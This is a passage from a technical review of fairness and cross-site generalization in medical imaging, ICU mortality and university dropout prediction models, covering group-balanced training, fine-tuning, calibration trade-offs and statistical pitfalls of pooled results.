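If the features had the same distribution in every group, the model would satisfy demographic parity. That is a poor goal when a disease is more common in one group, since any feature that reveals the disease also reveals something about the group. A conditional version therefore compares only patients with the same true label. If the features had the same distribution across groups among those patients, the model would satisfy equalized odds. In practice, the network is trained against only one adversary, and a better one might still be able to predict the group from the features.

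### Closing the gaps at the source

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. Three of the tasks were to detect pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, and effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the fourth was to recognize an X-ray with no finding. The training methods were standard training, resampling, group DRO, both kinds of adversarial training, and averaging a model's coefficients during training.

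The researchers focused on underdiagnosis, where the model classifies an ill patient as healthy. This error is a false negative for the three diseases but a false positive for "no finding", since a positive prediction there means the patient is healthy.

With standard training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 points. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training produced models that closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Resampling narrowed gaps only in some cases. Each combination of task and grouping had 216 models, so the smallest measured gap is partly due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point reduction between groups of more than 7,000 images each.

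Yang and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the worst-served group's AUROC instead of the overall AUROC, and the result held. This partly addresses the concern that the gaps closed because the best-served group got worse, although AUROC does not show whether a group's error rates rose.

They then measured how much each model's features revealed about patients' groups by freezing the features and fitting a logistic regression to predict age, sex or race from them. Models whose features revealed more had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight. This suggests that the models used group membership as a shortcut but does not prove it, because a network can encode information that it doesn't use in its predictions.

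### The calibration cost

Equal error rates conflict with calibration when groups have different outcome rates. If 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones have no finding, the odds of no finding are 1.5 and 0.25, a ratio of 6. If error rates are also equal at every threshold, patients with the same true label have the same distribution of scores in both groups. By Bayes' rule, a given score then multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor. A score that corresponds to a 50% chance of no finding for a younger patient (odds of 1) therefore corresponds to a 14% chance for an older one (odds of 1/6), so no single probability is right for both.

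Yang and colleagues measured calibration error in their "no finding" models by sorting predictions into ranges and averaging the difference between predicted and observed rates. Models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration error, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. These models also had lower F1 scores.

How much miscalibration matters depends on how staff use the model. A hospital that only wants a yes-or-no flag may accept miscalibrated scores, but a radiologist who sees "50% chance of no finding" for an older patient may be falsely reassured. Recalibrating each group separately would correct the probabilities, but using a single risk threshold for all patients would then make the error rates unequal again.

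### Fairness at other hospitals

For the external test, Yang and colleagues combined five other collections: CheXpert from Stanford, two from Maryland, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. These differ from MIMIC-CXR in many ways. Patients over 80 account for 15% of the images in MIMIC-CXR but under 1% in both Maryland collections, and 22% of the VinDr images are of children. Ktena and colleagues note that CheXpert and the NIH collection followed separate labelling procedures, so the labels may also differ in meaning. Because this is a compound shift, we cannot tell from the results which kind of shift caused the harm.

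Models with a higher overall AUROC in Boston also had a higher one elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For effusion with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would also have given one of the fairer models elsewhere. For pneumothorax with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

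These correlations describe how models rank against one another, not how large their gaps are. Even with a correlation of 0.98, every model could have a larger gap at the target site than at the source site. A negative correlation may matter little if all the models have small gaps.

Yang and colleagues also split the change in a gap into the contribution of each group:

target gap = source gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

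A "no finding" model was trained on CheXpert with standard training and then tested on MIMIC-CXR. Its false positive rate is the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared. On CheXpert, the rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than on CheXpert, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

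Some of the increase may come from the choice of threshold. The journal version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used the threshold that maximized F1 on each dataset, and F1 depends on the outcome rate. "No finding" applied to 10% of CheXpert images and 40% of MIMIC-CXR images, and a higher rate usually favours a threshold that flags more people. That could raise the false positive rate for both sexes without changing how well the model ranks patients. It would not by itself explain why the false positive rate rose so much more for women.

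Group-balanced training at the source would have had little to correct here, because the gap was almost zero before the move. A hospital could use the split to identify women as the group to investigate, but it would need labelled images from its own patients to calculate the split.

### Choosing a model without target data

Developers often have to choose a model before seeing any target data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing so. They first discarded models whose AUROC on source validation data was more than 5% below that of the best model with standard training. They then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models, using source data alone. They measured how much the chosen model's gap at an external site exceeded the smallest gap any of the models achieved there, and averaged this excess over 42 combinations of site, task and grouping.

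Models chosen because their features contained the least information about patients' groups had smaller external gaps, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the source. When the researchers took the model from each training method that was fairest at the source, adversarial training had the smallest average external gap.

One plausible explanation is that a small gap at the source site can result from two differences that cancel out, as with the age-specific thresholds in the intensive-care example. If one of those differences is absent at the target site, the gap widens. A model that cannot recognize a patient's age is less able to produce differences that cancel out in this way. Without the AUROC requirement, the rule could select a model that ignores the image and therefore encodes no information about any patient.

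The p-value for the rule, which is below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstates the evidence. It was calculated by comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the results for each rule, and more resamplings would make it smaller. The underlying data are 42 combinations that share the same source models and only five external datasets. The average result also may not hold at a particular hospital.

The choice of model can depend on how the developer measures the group information in its features. Yang and colleagues used logistic regression, which finds only linear patterns. In Sourget and colleagues' tests of six models, a linear method predicted sex from MedCLIP's features with an AUROC of 0.59, the lowest of the six. A small neural network reached 0.94 on the same features, higher than for three of the other models. A developer using only the linear method would have chosen MedCLIP as the model whose features contained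 the least information about sex.

Hiding group information is also the wrong aim when group membership affects the disease directly. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should use a patient's sex to the extent that it reflects a real effect.

### Tests on imaging foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a specific task. These models also perform unequally across patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one with board-certified radiologists on five chest X-ray datasets from several countries. The model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients more often than other patients. Sourget and colleagues found clear age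 gaps in their six models but smaller gaps by sex and race, so the pattern varies with the model and data.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested the removal of group information more directly. They transformed the features of existing foundation models so that no linear method could recover age, sex or race from the data used to fit the transformation, then trained small disease classifiers on the transformed features. The age gaps in underdiagnosis shrank on held-out CheXpert patients. Because the researchers changed the features instead of only comparing different models, this result supports the idea that the classifiers had been using age. But they fitted the transformation on all the sampled patients, including the test patients, who came from the same hospital as the training patients. The experiment therefore supports Yang and colleagues' results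 at the source site but provides no evidence for their rule for new sites.

*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) describes several models fine-tuned on a balanced set of X-rays. Performance improved significantly, but fairness improved only for GLoRIA and got worse for the other models. MedCLIP performed best after fine-tuning but was less fair than the others.

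In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had better results from combining resampling with synthetic images. They resampled rare combinations of group and disease while training an image generator, added the generated images to the real ones, and gave small groups more weight when training the classifier. They report a relative improvement in fairness of 80% across four measures on CheXpert. They also report that tests on other datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, support gains beyond the original data. Because the method has several parts, the overall figure does not show how much resampling alone contributed.

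### Worst-group training on health records

Group-balanced training has helped less with models based on health records. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 212,140 Stanford patients and two intensive-care databases totalling about 52,000 patients. The models predicted death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The paper compared standard training on everyone with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, five versions of group DRO, and choosing the model with the best result for its worst-served group.

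With few exceptions, no method beat standard training for any group defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. No method improved predictions of readmission. For predictions of death at Stanford, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, reducing the average error in their predicted risks from about 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. Separate models improved calibration for patients under 45. Neither method generally improved AUROC.

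With patients grouped by age, group DRO made the Stanford mortality model worse for younger patients, probably partly because of how the method measures loss. The usual loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and it tends to be higher where the outcome is less predictable. In this hospital, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave each patient their age group's average risk would have a loss of 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Group DRO would therefore keep shifting weight to the oldest patients even if nobody could predict their deaths better. A version that subtracts this baseline from each group's loss did the least harm to younger patients.

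These results differ from the X-ray results partly because the two teams used different measures. Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a threshold, which a model can equalize by raising or lowering all of a group's scores. Fairness post-processing does the same by setting a separate threshold for each group. Pfohl and colleagues measured AUROC, loss and calibration within each group, and shifting all of a group's scores cannot improve its AUROC. The Stanford models also received age, sex, race and ethnicity as inputs, so they did not have to infer them.

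Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data on groups for which models perform poorly, or adding features that make those groups' outcomes easier to predict. They warn that balancing might help more with small samples, simpler models or very rare groups, because their own datasets were large and their models flexible. They trained and tested each model within a single database, so their results don't show how worst-group training on health records would affect subgroups at another hospital.

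## Intensive-care mortality models and fine-tuning on local data

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured racial differences in error when models based on health records move to other hospitals. They used data on 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in 2014 and 2015 from eICU, a database of US intensive-care units in one telehealth programme.

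The models were logistic regressions that predicted death in hospital from 14 features recorded in the first 24 hours of intensive care. These were age, whether the patient came for planned surgery, and 12 measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. The researchers compared only the ten hospitals with the most stays, and drew 1,631 stays from each so that a hospital's size would not affect the results. They also grouped the hospitals into four US regions and drew 5,000 stays from each region.

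### Changes between hospitals and between regions

The medians over all transfers, with the range of the middle half in brackets, were:

| Measure | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the target | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.83) | 0.80 (0.80 to 0.81) |
| Change in AUROC from the source | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the target | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
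| Racial difference in false negative rate | 9 points (5 to 17) | 4 points (2 to 7) |

AUROC usually fell only a little between hospitals, but models from the largest hospital lost a median of 0.087 at other hospitals, and some other models improved. Part of this spread is noise, because the source AUROC came from a tenth of each sample, about 163 stays with perhaps ten deaths. Calibration slopes were mostly below 1, so the predictions were too extreme.

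For the racial comparison, the researchers put African American, Hispanic and Asian patients in one group and everyone else in another. They flagged patients whose predicted risk exceeded the target hospital's death rate, then counted deaths among patients who were not flagged. Some model transfers disadvantaged the minority group, while others disadvantaged the majority. AUROC and calibration did not identify which transfers had large racial differences.

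Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara conclude that pooling hospitals by region improved AUROC and calibration but did not reduce the racial differences. However, the typical difference fell from 9 points to 4. Pooling also tripled the size of each sample, which alone would make a model's predictions less extreme.

Chance could produce most of these racial differences. Suppose 6% of patients die, 15% of those who die belong to the minority group, and the model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. A sample of 1,631 stays would then contain about 15 deaths in the minority group, and sampling error alone would produce a median difference of about 9 points between the two groups' measured miss rates. With 5,000 stays, the median difference would be about 5 points. When a model moved from the Northeast to the West, the measured difference was 8 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 20. The study is a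 good reason for a hospital to check a model's error rates by race, but it is weak evidence that moving a model makes them unequal.

### What differed between the hospitals

Every pair of hospitals had significantly different data. To find out why, the researchers used an algorithm that infers a causal graph from the data, whereas Schrouff and colleagues had assumed their graph. In the inferred graph, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. Region, number of beds and teaching status accounted for some of these effects. Race directly affected nine features, and four of those also varied by hospital.

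From this, the researchers infer that relations between features and death learned at one hospital will not hold for racial groups at another. The graph does not establish that, because covariate shift alone could make each racial group's features differ between hospitals. The overall difference between two hospitals' data was also a poor guide to how much performance changed.

### Transfers between countries

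In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) exchanged mortality models between a university hospital in Dresden, Germany, and MIMIC-IV, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models used 28 routine measurements from the first 24 hours. In both directions, a model's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.12 lower at the new hospital than at the hospital where it was trained. The drop was smallest for logistic regression and largest for a neural network.

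Models trained to predict stays of a week or longer lost more performance when moved from Boston to Dresden (0.15 to 0.20) than from Dresden to Boston (0.01 to 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the two hospitals differ in how they decide when a patient leaves.

The researchers plotted each feature's effect on predicted mortality to see what the models had learned. Heart rate had almost the same effect at both hospitals. The share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes had opposite effects, probably because Dresden records room air, at 21% oxygen, for patients who are not on a ventilator, which would be measurement shift. The effect of albumin, a blood protein, was also reversed, even though its distribution was similar at both hospitals, so comparing averages would have missed the problem. The plots showed the same patterns for the flexible models as for the simple ones, so the flexible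 models' extra losses probably came from subtler local patterns that the plots do not show.

Mortality models can do no better than chance in a new country. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested a recurrent neural network trained on MIMIC-IV on three other databases. Without retraining, its AUROC for death was 0.834 on eICU, 0.868 on HiRID (from Bern, Switzerland) and 0.489 on data from Amsterdam. The researchers confirmed that the units matched and attribute the Amsterdam result to differences in case mix and measurement practice. The Amsterdam data also lacked an index of earlier illnesses, but missing inputs are unlikely to be the main reason, because the model still worked on HiRID, which lacked 5 of the 16 inputs.

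These AUROCs are not comparable with the 0.80 in the eICU study, because the network used the last 48 hours of each stay. It had to distinguish patients close to death from patients about to leave intensive care, which is much easier than predicting death on the first day. After retraining, its AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.986 at the end of the stay, but between 0.824 and 0.906 a day earlier.

### Fine-tuning step by step

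Fine-tuning continues the training of a source model on patients from the target site. Unlike importance weighting, it needs those patients' outcomes. The hospital first copies the source model's parameters, θ_source, and uses them as the starting point, where training from scratch would use random numbers. The model then makes predictions for a batch of local patients, and the software calculates how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

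new θ = θ − η × (slope of the local loss at θ)

where η sets the size of the step. These steps repeat until the loss on a separate set of local patients stops falling.

The hospital can also freeze some layers of a neural network, leaving their parameters unchanged during fine-tuning. The early layers turn a patient's measurements into internal features, and the final layers turn those features into a predicted risk. Freezing the early layers leaves far fewer parameters to learn, so fine-tuning needs less data, but the model can't change how it turns measurements into features.

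Pardo and colleagues compared these options for predicting death:

| Training | Amsterdam | eICU | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 0.489 | 0.834 | 0.868 |
| Final layers fine-tuned | 0.926 | 0.931 | 0.977 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| From scratch (median of several runs) | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.971 |

Fine-tuning all layers worked better than fine-tuning only the final ones everywhere, most clearly in Amsterdam. It beat training from scratch by only 0.005 to 0.015. Reliability is a stronger reason to start from the source model, since one of four runs from scratch reached only 0.77 on eICU, and one of four reached only 0.71 on HiRID. All the retrained models used variables rescaled to local data, while the unchanged model kept Boston's scaling, so rescaling alone might have recovered part of the loss in Amsterdam.

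A second network predicted whether a patient would leave intensive care within 48 hours. Training from scratch gave AUROCs of 0.823 in Amsterdam, 0.716 on eICU and 0.759 on HiRID, while fine-tuning gave 0.815, 0.698 and 0.734. However, each patient contributed several predictions. When the analysis accounted for this, fine-tuning did slightly better in Amsterdam and training from scratch did slightly better on eICU. Pardo and colleagues still recommend training discharge models locally, because discharge depends on free beds and unit policy as well as on the patient's condition. The problem with length of stay in Dresden supports that reasoning.

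The fine-tuned mortality models ranked patients very well but were still poorly calibrated. Their calibration slopes were between 2.8 and 3.5, which means their predicted probabilities were much too close together. A hospital would need to recalibrate the models before using these probabilities.

### How a penalty affects a small subgroup

With little local data, fine-tuning can fit accidents of the sample and lose what the source model had learned. One safeguard is to penalize movement away from the source parameters:

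choose θ to minimize L_target(θ) + λ‖θ − θ_source‖²

L_target is the average loss on local patients, and ‖θ − θ_source‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large λ keeps the source model. Freezing a layer is like making λ infinite for only that layer's parameters.

The simplest possible model shows what λ does to a small group. Let the model have one parameter per group, which is the risk it predicts for everyone in that group, and let the loss be the squared error. If a group makes up a share s of the local patients and has an observed outcome rate r, the best prediction for it is

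predicted risk = (s × r + λ × r_source)/(s + λ)

where r_source is the source model's prediction. The prediction is a weighted average of local and source risk, and the local part gets a weight of s/(s + λ). The same λ therefore holds a small group closer to the source than a large one.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 local patients, 50 of them in the smaller group, and the source model predicts a 10% risk for that group. The last two columns give the typical error in the group's predicted risk (root mean squared error, in percentage points) if its true local risk is 20% or 10%:

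| λ | Weight on local data, larger group | Weight on local data, smaller group | Error if true risk is 20% | Error if true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 83% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 20% | 8.1 | 0.8 |

A larger penalty λ is always better if the group's risk has not changed, because it replaces a noisy rate estimated from 50 patients with the correct one. If the risk has doubled, a small penalty helps but a large one does harm.

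The hospital doesn't know which column applies. It would normally choose the λ with the lowest loss on held-out local patients, 95% of whom belong to the larger group. If that group's risks are the same as at the source, the hospital will tend to choose a large λ, and the smaller group's prediction will stay near 10% even if one in five of its members dies. Using a separate λ for each group would avoid this problem in principle, but 50 patients are too few to choose one reliably. Giving the smaller group more weight in the loss, as in group-balanced training, raises s and moves that group's prediction towards its local rate, but also makes the prediction noisier.

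In a real network the groups share most parameters, so fitting the larger group also changes the predictions for the smaller one. When λ is small, this can erase patterns that the source model learned from many more of that smaller group's patients than the target hospital has.

### How much local data fine-tuning needs

Bohlen and colleagues trained mortality models on samples of 250 to 16,000 Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 additional records from Boston. The models trained only on Dresden patients began to outperform those trained on both sites at about 500 Dresden patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a model that fits a separate curve to each feature, and 4,250 for XGBoost. At Dresden's death rate of 5.7%, those samples contain about 29, 71 and 242 deaths.

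These break-even points apply to combining data, not to fine-tuning. With 500 Dresden patients, 99% of the combined training set comes from Boston, so the model mostly fits the Boston patients. Fine-tuning trains on the local patients last, so it might keep its advantage at larger sample sizes.

Other studies suggest that fine-tuning on local data helps. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) fine-tuned a large intensive-care model on different shares of the target data. Fine-tuned on 30% of the data, the model outperformed models trained from scratch on all of it, except on eICU, by far the largest target. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* fine-tuned a heart-failure model on about 8,700 MIMIC-IV patients. The fine-tuned model ranked patients better than both the unchanged source model and a model trained from scratch on the same patients.

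Foundation models for health records need fewer outcomes, because they first learn from patient histories without outcome labels. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested one that had learned to predict the next event in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They applied it to eight prediction tasks at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on MIMIC-IV. The average AUROCs were:

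| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model frozen, with a local logistic regression on top | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model first trained further on local histories | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains in the last row are statistically significant. After further training on local histories, the Stanford model needed 128 labelled patients per task to match the boosted trees, which had used all the labelled data.

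A hospital would have to collect more data than the figure of 128 suggests. Half of the 128 patients had the outcome wherever enough cases existed. At SickKids, where 0.6% of patients in the study died, finding 64 deaths would take about 11,000 admissions. The further training used the histories of more than a million local patients, although further training on a tenth of SickKids' records gave results similar to training a foundation model from scratch on all of them. The researchers also kept full-sized validation sets, which a hospital with 128 labelled patients would not have.

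Models again transferred less well for outcomes that depend on local practice. At both of Guo and colleagues' sites, the locally trained trees predicted long stays best. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) reports a similar limit for a model moved from MIMIC to a second health system. Fine-tuning on 5% of the local data improved predictions of intensive-care admission and mechanical ventilation, but some of the shortfall remained. The paper attributes the difficulty to hospital policies, bed availability and pandemic triage, which the records may not capture.

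The evidence on freezing layers is mixed. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that training only the final layer did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, contrary to Pardo and colleagues' results. Its model was pretrained on both eICU and MIMIC-IV, so its early layers may have been less specific to one hospital. The test was also easier, because it used MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV.

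### Subgroup results when hospitals add outside data

Few studies report how subgroup performance changes with the amount of local data. Guo and colleagues say they did not explore fairness, and the main results from Bohlen and colleagues and from Pardo and colleagues are for whole populations. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* breaks down a mortality model's performance by subgroup on general wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals, though it does not vary the amount of local data. AUROC was similar for women and men, but ranged from 0.87 for infectious diseases to 0.75 for a category made up mainly of palliative-care patients.

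The closest evidence comes from studies that added another hospital's records to the training data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 eICU hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, added data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". This group made up 5% of the hospital's patients, or about 21 people in a test sample of 400, so one extra error would lower the group's accuracy by about 5 points. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) likewise found that adding an eICU hospital could raise or lower overall AUROC.

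Neither of two obvious criteria for choosing the second hospital, a higher share of patients from the target subgroup or greater similarity between the two hospitals' patients, reliably predicted an improvement for that subgroup. Accuracy tended to be higher when the share of the subgroup that the model flagged was closer to the share that had the outcome. This relation is partly automatic, because a model that flags too many or too few people must make at least as many errors as the excess or shortfall. A hospital also needs outcome data for its own patients to calculate the difference between the two shares.

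Tan and colleagues then recalibrated the models and report that this improved both the best and the worst results, but in their figures the worst result became worse for two of the three racial groups. In the worst case, adding data lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.1 points without recalibration and 5.9 with it. For the "other" group, the loss grew from 3.4 points to 13.0. The recalibration used only 200 patients, drawn from both hospitals when the training data were mixed, so it may have fitted the models to the wrong population. Hospitals could also average models trained at several sites without combining records, as the universities in the next section did.

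### Why pooled results can mislead

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can improve results for a subgroup across all hospitals combined but improve them little within each hospital. The paper examines prediction sets, which list the outcomes a model cannot confidently rule out. For an intensive-care patient, the set may contain "survives", "dies", both or neither.

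To build the sets, the researchers give each possible outcome a score of 1 minus its predicted probability. They then score the true outcomes of a separate group of calibration patients. With 99 such patients and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. A new patient's set contains every outcome that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, a patient with a 10% risk of death gets the set "survives", because survival scores 0.1 and death scores 0.9. If new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients, the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true outcome, will be at least 90% on average.

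Prediction sets can include the true outcome at the intended rate overall but far less often for some groups of patients. In one eICU test, the sets covered 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. Deaths were rare enough that most of the errors could fall among them while overall coverage stayed high. A stricter calibration raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the sets for 64% of patients then included both survival and death, which gave doctors no information about which to expect.

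You and colleagues wanted correct coverage both for patients who had a certain measurement on record and for those who did not. They therefore gave each group its own threshold. The test used 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals, with separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing. The table gives the change in the worse group's distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, compared with one threshold for everyone:

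| Model | All test hospitals combined | Average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −1.91 | −0.45 |
| XGBoost | −0.34 | +0.23 |
| Neural network | −1.17 | −0.04 |

Negative numbers are improvements. Most of the gain disappeared when it was measured within hospitals, and none of the within-hospital changes, including the apparent harm with XGBoost, was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. XGBoost's combined gain was not significant either.

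For logistic regression and the neural network, the main reason was that errors in opposite directions at different hospitals cancelled out. If a group's coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another with the same number of patients from that group, the combined figure matches the 90% target, although both hospitals miss it by 5 points. For XGBoost, the reason was that combined data give most weight to the hospitals where a group is common. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and 80% of patients at the first and 20% at the second lack the measurement. If coverage for these patients is 90% at the first hospital and 80% at the second, it is 88% in the combined data, but the average of the two hospitals is 85%.

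Both effects can occur however the groups are defined, so they can also distort racial comparisons. In the eICU mortality study, some transferred models missed more deaths in the minority group and others missed more in the majority. Within a region, these differences could partly cancel. The typical racial difference fell from 9 points between hospitals to 4 between regions, which could be due to cancellation, larger samples or both. Separating these explanations would require results for each hospital, but the minority group's error rate at a single hospital may be based on about 15 deaths.

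## Dropout models shared between four US universities

Averaging several sites' models lets a university benefit from other universities' data without seeing their students' records. Gardner and colleagues tested this at four public universities, which they call A, B, C and D:

| University | Training records | First-year retention | Underrepresented minority students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | 40% |
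| B | 1,000 | 57% | 24% |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | 36% |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | 14% |

The researchers trained the models on students who entered before fall 2019 and tested them on half of the fall 2019 entrants. They excluded later entrants to avoid terms affected by COVID-19, but the outcome for the test students was enrolment in fall 2020, during the pandemic. Conditions had therefore changed even for each university's own model, which may have reduced its advantage over models trained at the other universities.

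### Why the universities shared models and not records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires written consent before a US school releases a student's records. The exceptions include de-identified records and studies done on behalf of schools to develop predictive tests, run student aid programmes or improve instruction (Congressional Research Service, *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions*, 2026).

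The U.S. Department of Education's *Guidance for Reasonable Methods and Written Agreements* says that parties using FERPA's exception for studies must sign an agreement stating the study's purpose, scope and duration and when the researchers will destroy the data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, says in *FERPA Exceptions* (2024) that the law has no general exception for research and that schools may refuse any request.

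FERPA therefore makes pooling records costly but not impossible. Gardner and colleagues argue that many universities could not afford even to work out what they may share. Their study allowed each university to share only the parameters of its finished models, and only once. This ruled out federated learning, in which sites train one model together by exchanging updates over many rounds.

A model can run at another university only if both store the same features in the same format. The four universities' common format includes each student's credits, grades, admission test scores, demographics and majors. The researchers counted credits under federal subject codes so that they could compare courses across universities. They also included each student's grades relative to others in the same course, which should depend less on how strictly a university grades than raw grades do. Each university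 converted its own data, and a shared program checked the converted data.

Although the universities' data share a format, the same category may not mean the same thing at each one. University C recorded no students as having two or more races, compared with 4% to 5% at the other three, probably because it recorded race differently. The universities also used different procedures to record sex and ethnicity.

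### Direct transfer, averaging and stacking

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the models trained at the three other universities, each of which turns a student's features x into a probability. The study compared three ways of using them at the target:

direct transfer: p(x) = f₁(x)

averaging: p(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)]/3

stacking: p(x) = g(x, f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x))

Direct transfer uses one outside model unchanged. Averaging gives all three outside models equal weight, so predicted dropout risks of 10%, 15% and 35% become 20%. Gardner and colleagues call this "voting", although it combines probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. Neither method needs outcomes from the target university.

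Stacking requires dropout records from the target university, because the university trains a new model, g, on its own students. The inputs to g include grades, test scores and the predictions of the other universities' models. If one of those models is useless at the target university, g can give its predictions little or no weight.

The researchers tried penalized logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks. Logistic regression performed best, and the results below are for that method.

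### Results for all students

The table shows the change in AUROC compared with a model trained at the target university. Negative numbers mean the outside models did worse. The brackets in the averaging column give 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Target | Direct transfer, by source | Averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B −0.019, C −0.015, D −0.057 | −0.022 (−0.053 to 0.009) | +0.010 |
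| B | A −0.022, C +0.004, D −0.041 | +0.025 (−0.097 to 0.147) | +0.026 |
| C | A −0.094, B −0.079, D −0.043 | −0.050 (−0.109 to 0.009) | +0.006 |
| D | A −0.039, B +0.019, C +0.013 | +0.003 (−0.126 to 0.132) | 0.000 |

Direct transfer caused a statistically significant loss in three of twelve cases: from D to A, from A to C, and from B to C. The paper's text lists D both among the universities where direct transfer worked and among those with mixed results, but its detailed figures show the mixed results were at A and C.

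Averaging did better than the typical single outside model at all four universities, but it beat the best one only at B. Its main benefit is that a university without outcome data does not have to guess which outside model to use. Stacking did not improve significantly on the local model anywhere.

The local models ranked students about equally well but had quite different coefficients. The cosine similarity between two models' coefficients, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.46 for A and B to 0.17 for C and D. Yet D's model performed best at C of any single outside model, so similarity between coefficients did not reliably predict which model would transfer well. Many features overlap, such as the various measures of grades, so models can weight them differently and still rank students similarly.

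### No significant difference is not equivalence

Gardner and colleagues conclude that averaging performs about as well as a local model at every university. The differences are not statistically significant, but a study with few students can miss a large loss. The standard errors were about 0.016 at A, 0.03 at C and 0.065 at B and D, so even the largest loss in the table, 0.094, would not have been significant at B or D.

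B's results are uncertain because B is small. D's results are also uncertain, even though it has the most students, because AUROC compares students who leave with students who stay, and only 2% of D's students leave. The standard errors imply that D's test data included at most a few dozen students who left.

An equivalence test would suit the researchers' claim better. The analyst chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say 0.05, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Averaging barely passes at University A, where the interval runs from −0.048 to 0.004, and fails at the other three universities.

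The evidence at C suggests a real loss. The p-value was 0.096, although the text says all the p-values were above 0.1. The average loss across the four universities, weighted by precision, is about 0.024, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.002. Averaging may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, which could be acceptable for a university that has no model of its own.

These intervals may be too wide, because the standard errors appear to treat the two models' results as independent even though both models scored the same students. A paired comparison, which uses the differences in how the two models rank those students, would probably be more precise.

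### Gaps between intersecting groups

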